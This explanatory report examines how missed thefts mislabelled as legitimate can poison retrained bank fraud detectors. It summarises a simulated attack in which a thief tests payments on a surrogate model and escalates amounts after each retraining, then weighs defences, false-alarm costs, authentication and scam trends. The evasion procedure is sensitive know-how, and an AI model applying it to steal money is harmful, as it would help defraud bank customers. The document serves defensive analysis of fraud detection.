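Until the victim reports the theft, the bank's records list it as a legitimate payment. If the bank retrains its detector before then, the detector learns from a fraud labeled as legitimate. The argument that retraining alone does not restore robustness assumed correct labels, so wrong labels make the bank's position worse.

### How missed thefts change a weight

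A missed theft affects the detector in four steps:

1. A thief sends a payment that scores below the threshold.
2. The bank records it as legitimate, because nobody has reported it.
3. The next update fits the detector to the bank's records, including this one.
4. The new detector gives similar payments lower scores, so larger thefts get through.

Suppose the invented payment detector's score is the log-odds of fraud. The weight on a new payee is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of the odds of fraud for new payees to the odds for familiar ones. Suppose also that among customers' first payments of the day under 7,500 euros, all of which pass, there are 10 frauds for every 10,000 legitimate payments to familiar payees and 74 for every 10,000 to new ones. The odds are 7.4 times as high for new payees, so the weight is about 2.

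Now suppose victims report only 45 of those 74 frauds before the next update. The records then contain 45 frauds and 10,029 payments to new payees recorded as legitimate, so the odds look only about 4.5 times as high and the weight falls to 1.5. If nothing else changes, a first payment of 8,000 euros to a new payee now gets through.

| Weight on a new payee | Score of the 8,000-euro payment | Result |
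|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 + 0 + 2 − 5 = 0.2 | Flagged |
| 1.5 | 3.2 + 0 + 1.5 − 5 = −0.3 | Passed |

Each of the 29 unreported thefts was under 8,000 euros, but together they raised the limit for such payments from 7,500 to 8,750 euros. A thief who splits the money into three payments can now take 22,300 euros in a day (8,700, 7,400 and 6,200) instead of 18,500.

Testing the new detector on the bank's own records would not reveal the damage. Those records list the 29 thefts as legitimate, so passing them would look correct and flagging them would look like false alarms.

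Once the victims complain, the bank can correct the labels, and the next update restores the weight. But if nobody notices a theft, its record stays mislabeled for as long as the bank trains on it.

### Late and missing labels

Label delay is the time a bank takes to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent. Selective labelling means the bank learns the outcome mainly for the transactions it chose to review. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how both arise in a system modelled on one that an industrial partner uses every day. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards, and the detector can learn from their findings at the end of the day. The bank discovers other frauds only when cardholders check their statements and dispute a payment. After a set period, such as a month, the system labels every undisputed payment as genuine.

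Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured the effects on more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week late. A classifier that unrealistically received every correct label at once did better than one that used only the late labels, which shows that label delay worsens fraud detection even without an attack.

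They then compared ways of using the two kinds of label. Training one classifier on the investigators' findings and another on the late labels, then averaging their probabilities, gave more precise alerts than training a single classifier on both. The late labels are so numerous that the recent findings have little influence in a pooled training set. A classifier trained only on the findings also gave more precise alerts than the pooled one, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments, because it had learned almost entirely from suspicious cards.

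The standard correction for a selective sample gives more weight to cases that were unlikely to enter it, so a payment with a 1% chance of review counts a hundred times and one with a 50% chance counts twice. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied this correction to the investigators' findings, the alerts became less precise. Investigators review the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction reduced the influence of the cases the detector most needed to learn from. The correction worked when the researchers instead drew the sample at random from payments above 500 euros.

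### Poisoning or ordinary change

Wrong labels are one possible reason that a detector misses more fraud after an update. Customers may also have started paying more new payees, as they do in December, in which case the weight on new payees should fall. Or thieves may have found a method that isn't in the detector's training data.

A bank can test whether wrong labels lowered the weight on a new payee from 2 to about 1.5 by waiting for the late reports, correcting the labels and refitting the same model on the same payments. If the weight returns to 2, the wrong labels were the cause. If it stays near 1.5, the payments themselves have changed.

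This test does not show whether anyone intended the damage. *AdvBench*, Biarese's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, points out that any successful evasion of a detector that retrains periodically also contaminates its training set. A thief who knows nothing about retraining lowers the weight just as much as a gang that planned to, although only the gang is poisoning the detector in the strict sense.

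### Thirty victims over eight weeks

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated a thief who exploits this loop. Carminati and two of his co-authors on the evasion study in the previous section also worked on the paper. Both studies used real bank transfers with artificial frauds added.

The thief has malware on the devices of thirty victims and can see their past payments. The attack repeats three steps:

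1. Study how much each victim usually sends, and when.
2. Create payments with similar amounts and times, and test them on a surrogate model. If the surrogate rejects a payment, reduce the amount and try again. Give up if the amount becomes too small to be worth stealing.
3. Send the payments that the surrogate accepts, wait for the bank to retrain, and start again with larger and more frequent payments.

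If the detector flags any of a thief's payments, the bank prevents further theft from that victim. Otherwise, the thefts enter the training set as legitimate payments. The detector gives more weight to recent payments, which increases the influence of new thefts.

Paladini and colleagues tested cautious, medium and greedy plans, in which the thief aimed to raise amounts by 75%, 125% and 175% a round, respectively, up to fixed limits. The researchers tested these plans against six detectors, which retrained every week or every two weeks. The active-learning detector combined the random forest with a neural network that looks for unusual payments. The thief had black-box, grey-box or white-box knowledge. Grey-box meant knowing the detector's features and retraining schedule.

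The table gives the total stolen from the thirty victims in eight weeks, in thousands of euros, when the detector retrained every two weeks. Each range covers the three plans, and each result is an average of three runs.

| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42–65 | 65–105 | 265–347 |
| Active learning | 47–63 | 51–60 | 213–328 |
| XGBoost | 147–265 | 117–190 | 363–468 |
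| Neural network | 218–309 | 253–310 | 461–555 |
| Logistic regression | 231–300 | 188–388 | 362–871 |
| Support vector machine | 187–350 | 206–305 | 836–1,029 |

The black-box losses ranged from 41,995 to 349,876 euros, or about 1,400 to 11,700 euros per victim. Knowing the features gave the thief a consistent advantage only against the random forest. As before, the detectors never caught the white-box thief.

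Each detector caught at least 90% of the frauds in ordinary testing, and they flagged between 4% and 9% of legitimate payments, far more than most banks could investigate. Even so, the black-box thief got between 49% and 83% of payments past them. The detectors eventually flagged at least one payment for between 54% and 91% of the victims, but often too late. Against the random forest, the median flagged payment came 10 to 16 days after the attack began.

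Some assumptions favour the thief. As in the earlier evasion study, the thief's surrogate learned from older payments at the same bank. More importantly, no victim in the simulation notices the missing money and calls the bank, so victims are protected only when the detector flags a payment. Real customers would often call within eight weeks, which would stop further thefts and correct the labels of the earlier ones.

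### Did poisoning cause the losses?

Paladini and colleagues attribute part of the thief's growing income to retraining on mislabelled thefts. Their experiment can't show how large that part is, because at least three other things also made later thefts bigger.

First, the thief planned to take more each round, with a minimum increase of 20% to 40% depending on the plan. The amount stolen per week rose by an average of 21% to 128% in the black-box tests, but it could have risen even against a detector that never changed.

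Second, a theft that the detector misses becomes part of the victim's history, from which the detector computes most of its features. In the invented detector, the payee no longer counts as new a day after a small first theft, which lowers the score of the next payment by 2. The 29 mislabelled thefts lowered it by only 0.5. The change in history also takes effect without retraining.

Third, the thief loses access to a victim as soon as the detector flags a payment. The victims who remain in later weeks are those whose accounts are hardest for the detector to protect, so the thief would seem to improve even if the detector stayed the same.

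The small number of mislabelled payments is another reason for doubt. The reported contamination rates imply that a black-box thief got between about 55 and 113 payments into a dataset of 475,767 that included about 4,850 labelled frauds. If 2% of the frauds to new payees in the invented example were mislabelled, the weight would fall by only about 0.02. The real effect may have been larger, because the stolen payments imitated ordinary ones and there may have been few labelled frauds of that kind to offset them.

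Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made little difference in most tests. The main exception was the neural network attacked by a white-box thief, where weekly retraining raised the losses from 461,000–555,000 euros to 729,000–914,000. Faster poisoning could explain this, but so could the extra rounds, which gave the thief more chances to raise the amounts.

A better experiment would run the same attack against two detectors that retrain on the same schedule. One would train on the thefts labelled as legitimate, and the other would train without them. Both would keep the thefts in the victims' histories, so any difference in the money stolen would come from the mislabelled training data. The published losses are good evidence that a patient thief can keep stealing from a detector that retrains, but without this comparison they are weak evidence that poisoning is the main reason.

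### Training on frauds made in advance

Paladini and colleagues propose a defence that starts before any theft. The bank turns random legitimate payments into artificial frauds. It keeps the amount and time, which a careful thief would copy from the victim, and changes what a thief can't easily copy, such as the payee's account and the internet connection. In the paper's example, a payment of 3,100 euros within Italy becomes a payment of the same amount at the same moment to a Spanish account, from a different network and without confirmation by text message. The bank keeps the artificial frauds that its current detector accepts, labels them as fraudulent and retrains the detector.

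This table compares the average amount stolen over the three plans, in thousands of euros.

| Detector | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, with defence | White-box, no defence | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Active learning | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
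| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |

XGBoost stopped the black-box thief almost completely, and the grey-box thief stole nothing from it. The defence helped less against a white-box thief, who knew about it. The detector still almost never refused this thief's payments, but the thief found fewer payments that it would accept.

The active-learning detector gained the least from the defence. The paper's introduction lists 31.89% as the smallest reduction in the amount stolen among cases where the defence did not stop the attack completely, but the results section calls the same figure an increase. The detailed results confirm that it was an increase, from 46,622 to 61,491 euros with the cautious black-box plan. With weekly retraining, the largest increase was 38.70%. Such increases may partly reflect chance, since each figure averages only three runs with different random victims.

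The defence also increased the number of legitimate payments flagged as fraud by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. A bank that already flagged 50,000 legitimate payments a day would flag between about 6,700 and 41,000 more.

The defence worked mostly by catching the first theft from each victim, before it could contaminate the training set. Once a theft got through, the defence was less effective against later ones.

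The test also favoured this defence, because the same team designed both the attack and the defence. The team chose the number of artificial frauds for each detector partly by testing on payments from its own white-box attacks. A thief who adapted to the defence might do better, and Paladini and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. But two other defences did worse in the same test. Filters that remove unusual payments brought no consistent benefit, because the stolen payments looked ordinary. Training the neural network on examples from the fast gradient sign method increased black-box losses by 13%, probably because these examples did not resemble the thefts.

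### Related experiments in Milan

Students at the Politecnico di Milano have tested variations of the attack. In *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura used several models together as the surrogate and attacked eight detectors, with fifteen victims in each test. A cautious white-box attacker stole between about 975,000 and more than 2.5 million euros through transfers within Italy, but only about 70,000 to 175,000 euros through transfers abroad, which the detectors treated as more suspicious. Increasing only the payment amounts worked better than increasing the number of payments.

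Biarese compared attacks that follow gradients with attacks that use only a surrogate's decisions. Payments sent by the gradient attacks were more likely to get through, but these attacks stole far less money except when the thief knew everything about the detector. Biarese attributes the smaller sums to a less accurate surrogate. The result fits the view that criminals have little reason to use gradients while simpler methods earn more.

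### Keeping wrong labels out of updates

The simplest remedy is to wait longer before learning from a payment. If only 5 of the 74 frauds are still unreported after a month, the weight on a new payee is 1.93 and the detector still flags the 8,000-euro payment, with a score of 0.13. But the detector is then not trained on any payments from the past month.

A bank can reduce this disadvantage by treating the two labels differently. A fraud label is reliable as soon as an investigator has confirmed it with the customer, so the detector can learn from it at once, while the "legitimate" label on an unchecked payment needs time. The separate classifiers that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested are a practical way to do this. The researchers also simulated sudden changes by joining payments from non-consecutive months. After the change, the precision of the combined classifier's alerts fell by 7.7%,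 compared with 12.5% for a classifier that used only delayed labels. In another test, when the delayed labels took 15 days to arrive instead of seven, doubling the number of days of investigators' findings more than made up for the longer wait.

Waiting doesn't help a bank find thefts that nobody ever reports, so it has to look for its own mistakes. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes KuafuDet, a malware detector that uses similarity between files to find suspicious ones it may have wrongly passed, then retrains on them. A bank could do something similar with payments that resemble newly confirmed frauds, though the payments of a thief who imitates each victim separately have little in common.

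Automatic filters face the same difficulty. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studied models that predict a number instead of a class, and found that existing defences failed when the attacker also tried to make the poisoned points hard to detect. It proposed a filter, BayesClean, that accounts for the model's uncertainty about each point. BayesClean did better than earlier defences, but this does not show that it would work on payments.

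In random review, investigators check a random sample of the payments that the detector passed. The bank learns the true label of each one whether or not the customer has noticed anything, and it doesn't have to guess what a missed theft looks like. But random checks find few frauds. If one passed payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, 100 checks a day find one missed fraud every 20 days on average. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because every such check leaves a more suspicious payment unexamined.

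A bank can find more missed fraud with the same number of checks by reviewing some kinds of payment more often. If one in 50 large first payments to new payees is a missed fraud, 100 checks a day on those payments would find about two. Every other payment still needs some chance of review, or thieves could learn which kinds are never checked. Because the bank sets these chances itself, it can correct for them. A fraud found among payments with a one-in-50 chance of review represents about 50 frauds, and one found where the chance is one in 5,000 represents about 5,000. This correction failed on the investigators' findings, but it can work here because these checks cover the payments that the detector passed.

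The bank can also keep an older version of the detector, trained on labels that there have been months to correct, and run it alongside the new one. Investigators would look first at payments that the old version flags and the new one passes. The 8,000-euro payment would be among them. If customers' habits had changed, many honest payments would be too. The investigators' calls would show which explanation was right.

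## What a fraud detector can promise against adaptive opponents

With correct labels, a bank can measure how well its detector handles frauds that have already happened. Suppose the detector flags 90% of last month's frauds. The thief behind each fraud could have sent other payments instead. Once thieves can respond to the detector, its detection rate depends on which of those payments they choose. If every thief has an alternative that passes, and finds it, the detection rate falls to zero, however high it was last month.

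A detection rate measured on past fraud does not guarantee any minimum rate against people who adapt to the detector. In Carminati and colleagues' simulated bank, XGBoost missed 6% of frauds in ordinary testing and 87% of those from a black-box attacker.

Robust accuracy gives a lower limit on a detector's accuracy, but only for altered versions of the frauds in the test. It can't cover a kind of theft with no earlier example in the bank's records.

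### Naming the attacker

A bank's promise is defensible only if it states what the attacker controls, knows and can spend, and it should limit the money lost as well as the share of frauds missed. Suppose the invented payment detector keeps its original constant of −5 and counts a payee as new for a full day after the first payment. The bank could then promise that a thief who controls one customer's account for one day, and knows the whole scoring rule, will take less than 26,250 euros if the money goes only to payees the customer has never paid before.

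That limit follows from the scoring rule, so no thief can exceed it within a single day. A thief with slightly longer can use the one-euro trick, wait a day and then send ten payments, the first just under 12,500 euros and each later one 1,250 euros smaller, which raises the limit to 68,750 euros.

For a detector made of hundreds of decision trees, nobody can work out by hand the maximum a thief could take. Attacking the model gives only a lower bound on that amount, so a firm upper limit usually has to come from outside the classifier.

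The number of successful thefts and the amount of money lost can also move in opposite directions. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects figures from British banks, successful thefts through online, mobile and telephone banking rose by 11% in 2025, while the money lost fell by 27%. A promise about only the number of thefts would have missed the fall in losses.

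Whose losses the promise covers also matters. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank reported that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim, less an excess of £100. The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), publishes data on these rules. A refund moves the loss from the customer to the bank but doesn't recover the money from the thief.

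### The price in false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a detector scores a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate payments. Thieves then learn to evade it, and detection falls to 50%. To get back to 90%, the bank has to lower the detector's threshold so far that it wrongly flags 3% of legitimate payments.

| Situation | Frauds caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are frauds |
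|---|---|---|---|
| Before evasion, 1% false positive rate | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| After evasion, same threshold | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |
| After evasion, 3% false positive rate | 900 | 29,970 | 2.9% |

The lower threshold catches 400 more frauds and stops 19,980 more honest payments, which is about 50 for each extra fraud. The bank would also need nearly three times as many investigators to check every flag. If a false alarm costs £5 in staff time and annoyed customers, each extra catch costs about £250. That is worth paying to stop a £2,000 transfer, but the average loss on a defrauded British card in 2025 was £158, according to UK Finance. This average includes cards that banks blocked partway through the fraud, so a miss could cost more. Even so, small thefts make a low threshold hard to justify.

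The restored 90% is no more guaranteed than the first one, because thieves can adapt to the new threshold. Lunghi and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, adding a defence when nobody is attacking. If the bank had gone to 3% before any evasion, it would have caught at most 100 more frauds while raising the same 19,980 false alarms.

### Chips and passcodes

A bank can avoid some of this cost by using a signal that thieves can't set. The magnetic stripe on a card holds fixed data that anyone with the right device can copy. A chip computes a new code for each payment using a secret key that never leaves the chip, so a copy of the stripe isn't enough. Annual losses from counterfeit British cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and UK Finance credits chips for a decline that began in 2008. The switch required replacing every card and every shop's terminal.

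Criminals responded to chip cards by using copied cards in countries that still accept the magnetic stripe, and by spending stolen card details online, where no terminal reads the chip. Remote purchases of this kind now account for 71% of British card fraud losses. Some of this shift online would have happened anyway, because honest shoppers moved online too.

Strong customer authentication is meant to protect those purchases. Since 2020, European law has required customers to give two independent proofs of identity for many electronic payments, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The EBA found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require these checks. Authentication may not explain the whole gap. Cyprus's central bank found that card fraud was about 24 times more likely across borders than at home,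 and partly blamed poor cooperation between payment companies in different countries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026).

For credit transfers, the figures can show more fraud among authenticated payments than among the rest. The likely reason, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025), is that banks apply authentication more consistently to large or risky transfers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether authentication works.

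Extra steps irritate customers, so the rules allow exemptions. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports wide use of the exemption for transaction risk analysis, which lets a payment company skip authentication if its own assessment rates an online card payment as low-risk. The second safeguard therefore depends on the first, and a thief who gets a good score from the risk model may never be asked for a passcode. The article also reports higher fraud rates in some transfers to payees the customer had marked as trusted, a weakness much like the one-euro trick.

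According to the EBA, newer frauds often target exempt payments or manipulate customers into authenticating the payment themselves. In Britain, criminals talk people into reading out their one-time passcodes, then use them to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. The average loss per remote purchase case still fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, and UK Finance attributes falling losses per case to the difficulty the passcodes add. But the number of cases more than doubled over the same period, to 3.2 million.

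The Paypers' *UK Finance*, a news report on the figures for the first half of 2026, shows another shift in fraud. Remote purchase cases fell by 19% from a year earlier, after campaigns that told customers never to share a passcode, while remote banking theft cases rose by 38%.

### When the customer sends the money

Authentication shows who is making a payment, but not whether someone has tricked them into it. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud, and it cost their customers £576.4 million in 2025, 19% more than the year before.

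A payee check compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. It works against a criminal who poses as the customer's solicitor and supplies new bank details. Scams of this sort, in which the victim means to pay someone genuine, fell from over half of these losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Payee checks don't explain the whole fall, since UK Finance also points to warnings and advertising campaigns. In the euro area, such checks did not become mandatory until October 2025, and Cyprus's central bank has so far said only that it expects them to help. The checks also cause problems for honest people, such as a builder whose account and business have different names.

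A payee check doesn't help if the victim wants to pay the criminal. Someone who buys a car that doesn't exist, or invests in a fake fund, has the right name and account number. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. Part of the rise probably comes from frauds committed in earlier years, since victims of investment scams can take years to realise what has happened and the figures count a fraud when the bank confirms it.

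These scams are also hard for a classifier to detect because the real customer logs in from the usual phone, so the signals that a thief can't control all look normal. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small, ordinary-looking payments, which make the larger ones that follow harder to detect. The average romance scam involves 9.7 payments. The criminals may be trying to build trust rather than evade the detector, but their scams affect a customer's history much as the gradual thefts do in Paladini and colleagues' simulation.

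### Delays, limits and vague refusals

Holding a payment for a day gives a customer whose account has been hijacked time to notice. For a customer who has believed in a fake investment for months, the delay helps only if someone uses it to change their mind, because otherwise they will confirm the payment the next morning.

Under the Banking Protocol, trained staff in British bank branches call the police if they suspect that a customer is being defrauded. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid £16,000 for work on their gutters went back to their branch for another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. UK Finance says that the scheme stopped £58.8 million of fraud in 2025, from about 12,000 emergency calls. But only about 1% of the year's authorised fraud payments went through branches, while 79% went through mobile banking,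 where no member of staff sees the customer. A hold on mobile payments would reach far more victims, but it would also delay legitimate payments, such as those for second-hand cars.

A limit on payment amounts is the one safeguard that bounds the loss however the classifier performs. If customers can send at most 2,000 euros a day to new payees, and a thief can't raise the limit, then each hijacked account loses at most 2,000 euros a day to such payees. The bank's total loss also depends on how many accounts thieves get into and for how long, so the limit alone doesn't cap it. British card fraud has moved toward smaller losses on more cards, for whatever mix of reasons. The number of defrauded cards doubled between 2016 and 2025, while total losses fell slightly.

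Vague refusals are meant to make probing harder. If the bank gives the same message for a suspicious payment, a wrong security code and an empty account, a fraudster learns less from each refusal, but an honest customer also learns less about what to fix. The security benefit is probably small, because both Lowd and Meek's procedure and the FRAUD-RLA attack need only a yes or a no. The case for vague refusals rests almost entirely on reasoning and simulation, so field evidence would be useful.

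### Sharing what banks know

A thief who moves to another bank starts with a clean record unless the banks share information. In 2025 UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records, which it credits with savings of £4.9 million. That is about £5 a record, and a small fraction of the £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud that banks say they stopped. Issuing banks also got back 2.8 million compromised card numbers, and once a bank blocks a card, its number is useless to anyone who bought it.

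Sharing intelligence with companies outside banking may do more against scams, since two-thirds of authorised fraud cases start online. In a trial with one large platform, shared intelligence improved the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. But sharing can also spread mistakes. If one bank wrongly lists a customer as a money mule (someone who passes on stolen money), that customer could have trouble opening an account anywhere.

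### AI-made identities and scams

BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud detection, wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report. They describe criminals who open accounts using deepfakes and invented identities, and "selfie injections", in which a fake picture or video is fed directly into the identity check, bypassing the camera. They give no figures for how common any of this is. They could be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence.

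There is little evidence of how much criminals use AI to commit fraud. Barclays found that 78% of British adults think AI has made scams more convincing, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026), but this measures worry, not crime. The consumer group Which? also blames AI for more sophisticated scams. In UK Finance's data, cases in which criminals used stolen or fake documents to open a card account in another person's name fell by 13% in 2025. However, *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed over 220,000 cases with the UK's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for a first half, driven by identity fraud and account takeover. The two datasets count different things, and neither shows how many of the criminals used AI.

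Open Banking (2026), the body behind the UK system for starting bank payments from other companies' apps, reports a more sober view from the firms involved. Their anecdotal impression is that fraud is becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different, and that manipulating people is still the main method. AI is well suited to this method because it can write plausible messages to many people at once, but it is not known how much of the recent growth it explains.

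AI-made identities may matter more for fraud detection than AI-written messages. Several defences, including the randomly chosen features that Tan and colleagues tested, rely on accounts being expensive for criminals to obtain. If convincing false identities become cheap, so do test payments and accounts to receive the money. A bank would then need to revise any promise that specifies the attacker's budget, even though neither the detector nor the payments had changed.

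### Fraud that moves and attacks in the laboratory

National statistics document one kind of adaptation well. When one route becomes harder, criminals switch to another country, channel or way of fooling the customer. UK Finance says better authentication and detection are pushing criminals towards scams in which victims make the payment themselves.

The totals suggest that criminals switching from unauthorised to authorised fraud explains only part of the rise in scams. Unauthorised losses fell by £41 million in 2025, while losses from authorised fraud rose by £92 million. In the first half of 2026 the fall was about £7 million and the rise about £57 million. Criminals may have moved more of their effort than these sums show, but scams also seem to be growing for other reasons. The jump in scam payments between accounts at the same bank, from 4,868 to 17,959 in 2025, may be another example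 of criminals adapting. Which? points out that the refund rules don't cover these payments, so banks have less reason to stop them. But the payments came to only £9.2 million, and nobody has shown that criminals chose them for that reason.

None of this shows a criminal searching for the weak spots of a particular classifier. The closest documented case is at the payment company in Tan and colleagues' study, where fraudsters bought old accounts to look trustworthy. Gradient attacks on fraud models, like those in FraudBench, remain laboratory work. Lunghi's doctoral thesis (2025) tested common attacks from the research literature and found that they worked poorly for card fraud, because they were designed for an attacker who knows and controls more than a card thief does. However, he also designed an attack, FRAUD-RLA, that suits the thief's position.

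### What evasion costs the thief

British banks stopped 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025, based on UK Finance's totals for money stolen and fraud prevented. That share should have fallen if adaptive criminals always won in the end. Card fraud losses also fell by about a third relative to card spending. The prevented total may overstate the banks' success, since a thief who fails with three cards and succeeds with a fourth could count as three successes for the bank. It also excludes cases where customers were tricked into sending money. Passcodes, chips and the police also helped prevent fraud, so the detectors were only partly responsible for these results.

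The effect on a thief's business is easier to see in the average take, which fell across all types of card fraud from £410 a card in 2015 to £158 in 2025. If a thief spends £40 (an invented figure) to get each card number and coax the passcode out of its owner, making a £10,000 profit would take about 27 successful thefts at the 2015 average and about 85 at the 2025 average. Each theft is another chance for a victim to complain, for a bank to trace the receiving account, or for the police to find the thief.

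A detector should also be compared with having no detector, rather than with its 90% score on last month's fraud. In the invented example, the evaded detector still catches 500 frauds in a million payments. If each was worth £2,000, it saves £1 million, while the false alarms cost about £50,000. Without it, the thieves would not need to trim their payments, wait a day or practise on a surrogate, and could empty the account in one transfer.
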